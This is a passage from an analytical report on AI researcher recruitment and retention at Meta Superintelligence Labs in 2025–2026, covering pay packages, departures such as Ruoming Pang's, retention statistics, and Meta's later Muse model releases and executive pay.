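| Shuchao Bi | Unknown | Signed 27 June 2025 | None known | | Gurman and Wagner |
| Huiwen Chang | Unknown | June 2025 | None known | | Fortune |
| Ji Lin | Unknown | June 2025 | None known | | Fortune |
| Joel Pobar | Unknown | June 2025 | None known | | Fortune |
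| Jack Rae | Unknown | June 2025 | None known | | Fortune |
| Hongyu Ren | Unknown | Signed 27 June 2025 | None known | | Gurman and Wagner |
| Johan Schalkwyk | Unknown | June 2025 | None known | | Fortune |
| Pei Sun | Unknown | June 2025 | None known | | Fortune |
| Jiahui Yu | 700 million yuan (about $100 million) | Signed 27 June 2025 | August 2026 | His own startup | Gurman and Wagner; 智东西 |
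| Shengjia Zhao | Unknown | Signed 27 June 2025 | None known | | Gurman and Wagner |
| Ruoming Pang | More than $200 million | July 2025 | February 2026 | OpenAI | Bloomberg; Reuters |
| Matt Deitke | About $250 million | Summer 2025 | None known | | New York Times |
| Andrew Tulloch | Undisclosed | October 2025 | September 2026 | Anthropic, unconfirmed | TNW |
| Jason Wei | Unknown | After June 2025 | None known | | Kan and colleagues |
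| Hyung Won Chung | Unknown | After June 2025 | None known | | Kan and colleagues |
| Zhiqing Sun | Unknown | After June 2025 | None known | | Kan and colleagues |
| Ethan Knight | Unknown | Summer 2025 | August 2025 | OpenAI | Field; The Decoder |
| Avi Verma | Unknown | Disputed | August 2025 | OpenAI | Field; The Decoder |
| Rishabh Agarwal | Unknown | Never started in TBD Lab, according to Meta | August 2025 | Unknown | Field |

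Ten of the eleven people in the memo, and eleven of the fourteen (79%), have no known exit. Some may still have left, since Meta doesn't publish a staff list and someone less famous could have gone without news coverage. Zhao is more likely to still be there, because the departure of MSL's chief scientist would almost certainly be noticed.

Kan and colleagues provide a little evidence that the others stayed. In July 2026, they named Zhao, Bansal, Pobar and Rae among the prominent hires in the first intake and mentioned no departures among them, though they reported that a newer recruit had quit. Their list of later hires omits Pang, who had left five months earlier, so they may have left out people who had gone. But they were describing whom Meta had hired and didn't set out to check who remained.

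Zuckerberg's list is also far from complete. Kan and colleagues cite a report that Meta had poached at least 14 researchers by the end of June 2025, three more than he named. An organisation chart by The Information showed more than 60 leaders and researchers at MSL by January 2026, nearly 30 of them reporting directly to Alexandr Wang. Most of these people's pay and length of stay are not publicly known.

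### The first exits, in August 2025

The Decoder (2025) reported on 27 August that Knight and Verma had each spent less than a month at MSL. Two days later, Meta spokesman Dave Arnold confirmed to Field that Knight had left TBD Lab within a month of joining, but said Knight was the only active member to have done so. Arnold said that Verma and Agarwal had never started in roles there.

The two accounts may conflict less than they appear to. TBD Lab is one small team in a division of thousands, so a person could have joined Meta, or begun the paperwork, without starting work in that lab. Arnold's wording allows for this, and it also gives Meta the lowest possible count. Observer later reported that Verma backed out before joining, which supports Meta's account in his case.

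Whichever version is right, these exits are weak evidence about whether deferred pay keeps researchers. Someone who leaves in the first month has earned almost none of the pay that vests over time, and their old employer may be glad to have them back on roughly their old terms. A clawback could recover a signing bonus, but it would leave them no worse off than before they joined.

Meta nearly lost Zhao, a much more important researcher, that summer. The Financial Times reported that he had signed papers to return to OpenAI shortly after joining Meta. Meta responded by giving him the title of chief AI scientist, according to four people whose account The Decoder summarised. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said that Zhao had co-founded MSL and had held a leading role from the start. The Decoder pointed out that this doesn't contradict the report that he almost left.

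If the report is accurate, Zhao's original package wasn't enough to keep him for even a few weeks, and a more senior position was at least part of why he stayed. Nobody has reported whether he also got more money. The table lists him as having stayed, along with people who may never have considered leaving.

### Long-serving staff

Most of the people who left MSL in its first two months had never received a special recruitment package. Business Insider counted at least eight departures, according to TipRanks, mostly veterans who had helped build Meta's core AI infrastructure, but also some newer hires. Gizmodo reported that some of the veterans went to OpenAI after years at Meta. Chaya Nayak, who directed product management for generative AI, also moved to OpenAI. Field notes that she had worked in the wider division, not in TBD Lab.

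Meta replied that "some attrition is normal for any organization of this size" and that most of the eight had been there for years, which matches Business Insider's description. The point about attrition is also reasonable. If a division of 2,000 people loses 10% of its staff a year, about 33 people leave every two months, so eight is probably just the number that reporters could identify.

Still, normal attrition can include people a company badly wants to keep. Veterans who build training systems are useful to a rival in much the same way Pang was. They also had a new reason to consider leaving, because Meta was paying newcomers many times what it paid most existing staff. None of the reports say that anyone left over this pay gap, but it could cause the kind of resentment that Mark Chen had wanted to avoid at OpenAI.

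A count of resignations should also exclude people Meta let go. Meta cut roughly 600 jobs from FAIR and its AI infrastructure units in October 2025, according to TNW's *Meta has hired five founding members of Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab* (2026). A year later, it parted with a group of safety specialists it had recently recruited from the startup Virtue AI. "Unfortunately, the arrangement didn't work out as planned," a spokesperson told Semafor (Gold, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*, 2026).

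The group included Virtue AI's co-founders Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo. Meta hired them in late June and dismissed them about three months later, according to *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고* (전, 2026), a Korean report on the Semafor story. Stone blamed clashing work styles and said that MSL would keep working on safety. No pay package could have prevented these exits, because Meta ended the arrangement.

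### Yu and Tulloch

Yu had helped create several OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o3. He left Meta in August 2026, days after a model release and about 14 months after he signed. 智东西, which put his package at 700 million yuan, reported that he was leaving to start a company.

His exit differs from Pang's because OpenAI could replace the shares Pang forfeited, while a founder has no new employer to do so. If Yu's award vested evenly every quarter over four years, he would have passed four of the 16 vesting dates and given up three quarters of the stock. Nobody has published his terms, which might have been better. He may also have expected a founder's stake to be worth more, which is plausible given that investors had valued Thinking Machines at $12 billion within months of its founding.

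Tulloch's decision is harder to interpret, partly because so many people are wrong about his pay. He turned down a $1.5 billion offer before joining on undisclosed terms, as TNW explained in September 2026. In April, TNW itself had written that he "reportedly received a $1.5 billion package over six years", which it thought might be the highest ever for one person in the technology industry.

The mistake affects how we judge his exit. If Tulloch had been due $1.5 billion spread evenly over six years, he would have forfeited well over $1 billion by leaving after eleven months, and he would look almost indifferent to money. His real contract may have been far smaller or much more front-loaded. The Decoder's *Mark Zuckerberg still seeks AI talent as Meta hires Andrew Tulloch* reports that Thinking Machines said he was leaving for personal reasons when he joined Meta, which doesn't establish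 what he was paid.

Tulloch told colleagues on 9 September that he was leaving Meta, one day after the company launched its Muse agent, which can send emails and shop for users. Albergotti, who first reported the departure, cited one unnamed source for the claim that Tulloch had waited for the launch. Albergotti also reported that Tulloch's reason for leaving was unclear.

If Tulloch had a one-year cliff, waiting another month would have brought him a quarter of a four-year award. The timing of his announcement suggests that he had no such cliff, that a new employer was covering the loss, or that he planned to stay on the payroll into October. TNW noted that his website still listed him at TBD Lab the day after the announcement.

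The report that Tulloch went to Anthropic is credible but unconfirmed. The Journal's Erin Woo and Meghan Bobrowsky cited people familiar with the situation. Tulloch did not tell his colleagues where he was going, and neither Meta nor Anthropic had confirmed the move when TNW wrote about it. TNW had reported the previous month that Anthropic paid the industry's highest salaries, so it could have afforded him.

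### An infrastructure recruit who quit within months

The exit most like Pang's may be that of someone Meta hired after him. Outlook Business' *The Stargate Shift* names the three OpenAI computing leaders who moved to Meta in April 2026 as Peter Hoeschele, Shamez Hemani and Anuj Saharan. One of them had quit by 9 July, according to Kan and colleagues, who blame "Meta's culture issues on the infrastructure org".

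They don't identify him or say where he went. An exit in June would fit their timing, but a return to OpenAI remains unconfirmed.

Pang had overseen AI infrastructure at MSL until that February, so a complaint about the culture there could be relevant to his exit too. Kan and colleagues give no source for the complaint, and it concerns one person who arrived after Pang had gone. It is still some evidence, because they were otherwise optimistic about Meta and thought it had the best chance of catching OpenAI and Anthropic. They warned that they would be much less optimistic if Meta let its top researchers leave. Yu and Tulloch both left within about two months of that warning.

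### Retention at other laboratories

Published retention rates are rough and mostly old. TNW, citing Fortune, gives 67% for OpenAI and 78% for Google DeepMind, but it gives no figure for Meta and doesn't explain how the rates were measured. The same two numbers appear in a 2025 report by SignalFire, an American venture capital firm, which used data from online career profiles to estimate the share of new employees still at each company two years later.

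| Company | Still there after two years |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% |
| OpenAI | 67% |
| Meta | 64% |

SignalFire invests in startups and promotes its data as a way to help them hire, so it benefits when its rankings get attention. People are often slow to update their profiles, and the figures cover employees in general, few of whom Zuckerberg contacts personally. Because the figures predate MSL, they can serve as a baseline for the 2025 recruits but can't show the packages' effect.

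If people leave Meta at a steady rate, 64% retention after two years implies about 73% after 17 months, the time between Zuckerberg's memo and early December 2026. At that rate, eight of the eleven people in the memo would remain, but ten have no known exit. Among the fourteen, 79% remain, only slightly above the 73% baseline. Famous researchers get more outside offers than ordinary employees, so matching the ordinary rate may be a better result than it sounds.

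DeepMind's figure is also partly due to its contracts. TNW reports that DeepMind enforces non-compete clauses of six to twelve months on full salary, which Meta can't legally use in California.

Other labs also lost prominent researchers in 2026. Google lost the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic in the same month that Noam Shazeer went to OpenAI, according to Axios. In August, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with three other senior researchers to start a company. OpenAI rehired three researchers from Thinking Machines in January, but by the end of August Barret Zoph had left for Google and Luke Metz for Meta, 凤凰网科技 reported. Losing two of three is a worse record than Meta's with its first eleven recruits, although three people are an even smaller sample.

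Some of these departures had little to do with pay. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in the week of Tulloch's announcement, warning that AI labs were gambling with people's lives. Joe Benton of Anthropic and Josh Engels of Google DeepMind left for independent safety research after raising similar concerns, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026). Researchers told Axios that they also cared about computing power, influence over what their lab builds, and freedom to choose their own technical approach. A rich employer can offer all of these, but only by giving some control to each person it wants to keep.

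### What fourteen people can show

With one exit among eleven people, the 95% confidence interval for the chance that such a recruit leaves within 17 months runs from under 1% to 41%. For three exits among fourteen, the range is about 5% to 51%. Even if each of the eleven had only the 73% chance of staying that SignalFire's figure implies, ten or more of them would stay about 16% of the time, so their good record could easily be luck.

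These sums treat each decision as independent, which is generous. Colleagues talk, and one departure can prompt another, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The evidence that the people with the largest offers were the most likely to leave is weak at best. Two of the three people added to the memo's list have left, compared with one of the eleven originally on it. If three of the fourteen left at random, at least two would come from a given group of three about 9% of the time. The other eleven may also have had very large packages.

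The pattern looks far stronger if Yu is counted among the researchers with known pay. Three of those four have left and none of the other ten have, which would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. But 智东西 reported Yu's pay in an article about his departure. If reporters look into people's pay when they resign, those who leave will tend to have published figures and those who stay won't, even if both groups earned the same.

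More data of this kind wouldn't show whether the packages kept researchers at Meta, because nobody knows how many of them would have stayed on ordinary pay. Finding out would require comparing them with similar Meta researchers who had smaller or faster-vesting awards, and only Meta has those records.

It is also early to judge retention, because a four-year contract signed in June 2025 had run for little more than a third of its term by December 2026, and some recruits may have signed for longer. Some of the ten people named in Zuckerberg's memo who are still at Meta may be waiting for a large amount of stock to vest before they quit, as ordinary employees often do.

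## What did the exit mean for Meta's strategy?

Most writers who covered Pang's departure in late February 2026 treated it as bad news for Meta. Few made predictions specific enough to check, but Meta has since released several models and an AI agent, so readers can compare the gloomier interpretations with what followed.

### How commentators read it

In Observer, Rachel Curry called the exit "another setback" for Zuckerberg's AI team and said it complicated his ambition to dominate the race to superintelligence. She listed it with Yann LeCun's resignation and quieter departures, such as engineer Bert Maher's move to Anthropic after 12 years at Meta.

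Business Today was more cautious about Meta, writing only that losing such a prominent recruit "could complicate" the company's plans. But it also described the move as part of a "consolidation of elite talent" around organisations that can build and run the most advanced models. That claim is stronger because it counts OpenAI among those organisations and seems to leave Meta out. If it was right, Meta should have had trouble building competitive models and hiring from the labs that could build them.

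Business Today also concluded that aggressive pay doesn't guarantee retention. Wallstreetcn made the same point, writing in its headline that 14 billion yuan couldn't keep Pang. (The figure in the English version is ten times too high, since $200 million is about 1.4 billion yuan.) But Pang's exit doesn't prove that money can't retain researchers, because nobody outside the two companies knows what OpenAI paid, and it may have offered him more than Meta did.

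A calmer view is that researchers often change jobs in a hot market and Pang was one of many. Curry came close to this view when she ended her article by calling his move the latest sign of an intensifying talent war, with Zuckerberg, Altman and Dario Amodei all spending freely. The best support for it came six months later, when Luke Metz was moving from OpenAI to Meta and Fried described him as the latest leading researcher to jump between several rival labs. On this view, Meta would keep losing and gaining well-known people, and no single exit would be strong evidence about its prospects.

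### The upheaval before Pang left

Commentators quickly saw a pattern in February because Meta had spent the previous six months reorganising its AI staff. When Wang split MSL into four groups in August 2025, he also dissolved the AGI Foundations group. Its leaders, Ahmad Al-Dahle and Amir Frenkel, moved to other projects under Wang, according to Outlook Business' *Meta Splits AI Group into Four Teams to “Accelerate” Push Toward Superintelligence*.

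Meta paused most hiring in the division at about the same time. In a post quoted on the website techyes, Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the changes "mundane" and said the pause was temporary. That seems to have been true, since Andrew Tulloch joined in October.

*Meta wants to speed its race to 'superintelligence'* (Goldman, 2025) quotes two analysts with different views of the August changes. Daniel Newman, chief executive of the research firm Futurum Group, said there was "some concern" because Meta's Llama models had apparently stalled while its rivals kept improving. He expected the new team to need time to settle in before it could build more competitive products. Mike Proulx of Forrester, another research firm, wasn't worried about the constant upheaval and said that pivoting "comes with the territory". Newman's forecast held up, since the new team took almost eight months to release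 its first model, which was competitive.

The October job cuts look more relevant to Pang, because they fell partly on AI infrastructure units and he worked in infrastructure. But no report says he lost his own staff, and he stayed for another four months.

LeCun left in November 2025 to start his own company. He publicly called Wang "inexperienced" and said Wang didn't fully understand AI researchers. Wang later told an interviewer that he met LeCun in India a few weeks after the comment, and that LeCun congratulated MSL on its first model. Wang's account comes from an AI-generated summary of the interview, lzwjava's *Alexandr Wang's First Meta Interview*, so the details may be unreliable.

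LeCun's exit is a poor guide to Pang's, though Observer's "steady stream of departures" groups them together. LeCun had founded the research lab that Meta was pushing aside and had an obvious reason to object to the new leadership. Pang was one of the people Meta hired to replace the old organisation. A company can lose long-serving staff because a reorganisation is working as intended, but losing a new recruit after seven months is harder to explain that way.

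### What Meta released afterwards

Meta released Muse Spark, MSL's first model, on 8 April 2026, six weeks after the news of Pang's exit. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis combines many tests into one score, its Intelligence Index. Muse Spark scored 52, behind only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to the firm's *Muse Spark* (2026). Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had scored 18 a year earlier.

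Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* describes Muse Spark as a reasoning model, the type Meta lacked in 2025. The model was weaker as an agent carrying out tasks with several steps. The Decoder reported that it scored 1,427 points on a test of office work, compared with 1,676 for GPT-5.4.

Later scores are confusing because the index's scale evidently changed. By July the original Muse Spark, unchanged, scored 43, which put it 17 points behind the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The new Muse Spark 1.1 scored 51, cutting the gap to nine points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026). In August version 1.2 scored 54, seven points behind the new leader, Claude Opus 5. That tied Meta with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, for third place among American labs, according to OODA Loop's *Muse Spark 1.2*.

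Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* gives that version a score of 37, which is 17 points below the previous score and also below the median of 44 for similar models. A minor update is very unlikely to have caused such a large drop, so the scale probably changed again. Even so, a score below the median suggests that Meta's lead over ordinary competitors was small or had gone.

Meta replaced it with Muse Wonder on 12 October. Muse Wonder was the first MSL model that Meta itself called frontier-class, meaning comparable with the best available. Artificial Analysis had already used the term for Muse Spark in April.

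Meta also changed how openly it released its models. It had let anyone download the Llama models, but Muse Spark was its first model that outsiders couldn't download. In October it released a downloadable version with 816 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) compares this version favourably with American rivals, but the claim doesn't cover the strong open models from China.

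The most visible product was the Muse agent, launched in the US on 8 September. Sources' *Mark Zuckerberg on Muse, Meta's biggest AI bet yet* explains that the agent has its own computer and works for the user around the clock. People downloaded the app more than 2.5 million times in about two weeks. On 21 October Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts, CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

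Ten million accounts is under 3% of the two countries' population, though it's a lot for six weeks. Opening an account is much easier than trusting an agent with one's email every day, and Zuckerberg's figure doesn't show how many people kept using the agent.

These releases count against the idea that talent was consolidating at labs other than Meta. Within two months of losing Pang, Meta had a model in the top four and had recruited three leaders of OpenAI's computing effort. Curry's claim is harder to test. Meta wasn't dominating the race by the autumn of 2026, nor was it close to doing so when Pang worked there, and his exit could have complicated Meta's ambition without stopping it.

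Progress on models also doesn't mean the organisation was healthy. Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026) reported in June that Wang had begun to "eke out results", but current and former employees also described early research problems and internal politics. The following month Fortune (2026) reported that the repeated changes had disoriented staff. In March Zuckerberg had created another group, Applied AI, and moved engineers into it to collect data, which some of them found mind-numbing. Fortune nonetheless described Meta's efforts to catch up as accelerating.

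### Who took over from Pang?

No report names Pang's successor. It is also unclear which job Meta needed to fill, because Wang's August memo put Aparna Ramani in charge of MSL Infra, while the press described Pang as the head of AI infrastructure.

*Meta AI Organization Chart*, an anonymous chart posted online, shows Ramani leading one infrastructure team, MSL Infra, and Pang leading a smaller one inside TBD Lab, the group that trains the largest models. The other TBD leaders on the chart are Jack Rae for pretraining (the first and longest stage of training), Hongyu Ren and Pei Sun for the later stages, and Jiahui Yu for models that handle images and sound.

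The chart is unofficial, but it fits Wallstreetcn's description of Pang's work on software for training very large models. If the chart is right, his job was narrower than most reports implied and much closer to the models. In that case, his replacement might have been a colleague from the same small team, whose promotion newspapers would not have reported.

Ramani announced on 14 April that she was also leaving, after nearly a decade at Meta, according to the website TinyFish. Meta therefore lost both of its AI infrastructure leaders within about two months. Three days before her announcement, Bloomberg reported that the three OpenAI computing leaders were joining Meta, though one of them had quit by July. They had mostly worked on securing data centre capacity, so they were more likely to replace Ramani than Pang, but no one has reported their exact duties.

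Losing two leaders of the same function so close together is better evidence of a problem than Pang's exit alone. It still isn't strong evidence, because a manager may leave after ten years at a company for many ordinary reasons.

### Did Meta turn out not to need him?

When Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, it said that it had rebuilt its AI systems from the ground up over the previous nine months, Fortune (2026) reported. Pang was at Meta for roughly seven of those months, which began in early July 2025, so the model doesn't show that Meta could easily do without him.

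Meta said the rebuilt systems could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power. It credited changes to the model's design, the training method and the choice of data. None of these is obviously Pang's work, but all depend on software that can run thousands of experiments and then one enormous training job without constant failures.

In an interview translated in Huxiu's *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026), Wang compared making a model to a long production line that takes many months. The team has to build the technical systems, prepare the data and do the pretraining, then build more systems for the later stages of training. Most of the infrastructure for a model released in April must have existed by February.

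The Muse agent is a slightly better test, because work on it began around the time Pang left. According to Huxiu, a team of fewer than 200 people had a prototype within one or two weeks in February 2026. They spent the next seven months making it reliable, testing and training it against a list of more than 100 abilities. Pang can't have had much to do with that work, but the agent runs on Muse models, which Meta trained with systems he may have helped build.

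If Pang's team had raised the share of time that Meta's chips spent on useful training from 70% to 77%, Meta would get 10% more training from the same chips. That gain would continue after he left, as long as somebody maintained the software. Meta would lose only the improvements he would have made next. Those might have been large, but benchmark scores couldn't measure the loss, because nobody can test the model Meta would have trained if he had stayed.

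Each later release depends less on work from 2025, so Muse Wonder is better evidence than Muse Spark of how Meta managed without Pang. By October, he had been gone for eight months, and Meta was training on new hardware. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) credits the Muse models to infrastructure that includes the first phase of Prometheus, a cluster designed to draw a gigawatt of power. Software for a smaller cluster seldom works unchanged on a larger one, so people other than Pang must have done a good deal of new work.

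Meta could evidently carry on without Pang, as a company of that size could without nearly any employee. We don't know whether it would have got further with him. We also don't know how much credit he deserves for Muse Spark, since Meta hasn't published an account of who built what.

### How Zuckerberg and Wang explain the rebuilding

Zuckerberg and Wang gave their own account on a podcast hosted by John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. Cheeky Pint's *Muse Wonder* (2026) calls what they did a "complete talent reboot".

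The strategy began in April 2025, after the poor reception of Llama 4, when Zuckerberg called Wang for advice and they talked for about 44 minutes. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reports that Wang sent Zuckerberg a long memo two days later on what he would do in his place. Its first principle was "talent density", the idea that a lab needs a small number of very good people instead of a large staff. The second was to be willing to start over.

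Zuckerberg had given much the same explanation in September 2025. In *I saw Meta's new AI lab*, he told Sources that Meta wasn't on course to reach the frontier and that he had decided to "take a step back and build a new lab". His explanation has been consistent, but in October 2026 he was promoting a new model and had a strong incentive to present the rebuilding as a success.

Meta built its lab around talent density, the idea that a few people matter enormously, and paid accordingly. By that reasoning, it lost something valuable when Pang left in February, whereas one departure would matter much less to a large lab with many interchangeable engineers.

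Wang gave a partial answer in the interview that Huxiu translated. He compared research to digging for diamonds, where a few finds are worth more than all the rest combined, and contrasted it with building a skyscraper, where steady work produces steady progress. A lab that thinks this way can accept some departures, because it needs only a few of its bets to succeed and can't know in advance which ones.

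The comparison suits researchers better than it suits Pang. Infrastructure is much more like the skyscraper, because every experiment depends on it and it needs steady maintenance.

According to lzwjava's summary, Wang also said it was an "incorrect assumption" that Meta's researchers were just motivated by money, and that most of them had very good financial prospects in their previous jobs. This is plausible for people with OpenAI shares. But he was the manager who had recruited many of them, so he was unlikely to say on a podcast that they came for the money.

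### What Pang cost Meta

At the end of 2025, while Pang still worked there, Meta decided to commit what Zuckerberg loosely called "$100 billion or $200 billion" to computing before anyone had seen the finished model. Zuckerberg remembers asking Wang whether he was sure it would work. The finance chief, Susan Li, took Wang aside several times at an executive meeting in Hawaii. She told him that Meta would be fine if the model was good, but that a bad one would be "very, very bad in financial terms".

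Li's warning was about the model, but it also helps to explain researchers' pay, because even Pang's package was small next to Meta's spending on data centres. Meta's capital spending, which is money for buildings and equipment, was $72.2 billion in 2025. Witman reports that Meta expected to spend $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026.

| Comparison | Amount | $200 million as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
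| Meta's investment in Scale AI | $14.3 billion | 1.4% |
| 70 hypothetical packages like Pang's | $14 billion | 1.4% |
| Capital spending in 2025 | $72.2 billion | 0.28% |
| Expected capital spending in 2026 | $130 billion to $145 billion | 0.14% to 0.15% |

In 2025 Meta spent about $198 million a day on buildings and equipment, roughly the value of Pang's entire multi-year package. At the 2026 rate, the package equals a little over half a day of that spending. Seventy such packages, spread over four years, would cost $3.5 billion a year, less than 5% of Meta's 2025 capital spending.

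The comparison with data centres is inexact because Meta can keep using a data centre for years whoever leaves, while a departing engineer takes his skills to a competitor. Meta also buys equipment largely with cash or borrowed money, but pays researchers mostly in shares, which dilutes the other shareholders.

Pang also never collected the full amount, so Meta paid much less than $200 million unless an unusually large part of his stock vested early.

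Meta may have lost work worth more than it paid Pang. If weaker engineering after his departure made $50 billion of AI equipment half a percent less productive, that alone would cost Meta $250 million. Nobody has measured any such effect, and a good successor might have prevented it. But the possible loss is large enough that the size of his package is a poor guide to what his exit cost.

There is no sign that the exit changed Meta's strategy. The company nearly doubled its capital spending, kept hiring from its rivals and continued with the products it had planned. The main organisational change in the following weeks was the Applied AI group. Fortune reported in April that many observers thought Zuckerberg was hedging his bet on Wang, since the group works alongside MSL. But according to an internal memo, the group's job was to supply data that improves the models, so it is unlikely to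 have been a response to losing an infrastructure manager.

### Executive pay after Pang left

Meta changed how it paid its most senior executives. In March 2026, about a month after Pang left, the company disclosed option awards that could be worth about $921 million each to Andrew Bosworth, Chris Cox and Javier Olivan. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance puts the maximum for Susan Li at $787 million, because she received fewer ordinary shares.

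These executives each got 653,865 options, which pay out only if Meta's share price passes certain levels within five years. For the maximum payout, Meta's market value would have to grow about sixfold. Bosworth, Cox and Olivan each also got 79,324 restricted stock units, worth about $53 million at Meta's share price in late April, and Li got 43,267, worth about $29 million.

The data firm Equilar, whose analysis the Forum published, compares the plan with Elon Musk's at Tesla. Musk had ten years to meet both market-value and operating targets. Meta's executives have about half that time, and their options depend only on the company's market value. Equilar notes that companies rarely offer such awards to anyone below the chief executive.

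The plan doesn't cover researchers, so it isn't evidence that Meta raised their pay or changed their contracts after Pang's exit. Researchers' pay may still have influenced the plan indirectly. Meta was reportedly promising some recruits far more a year than its best-paid executive earned, and executives who manage such people could reasonably ask for a chance to earn as much. Meta hasn't given that as a reason, however, and it had other reasons to want its leaders to care about the share price, since it was about to spend more than $100 billion on equipment.
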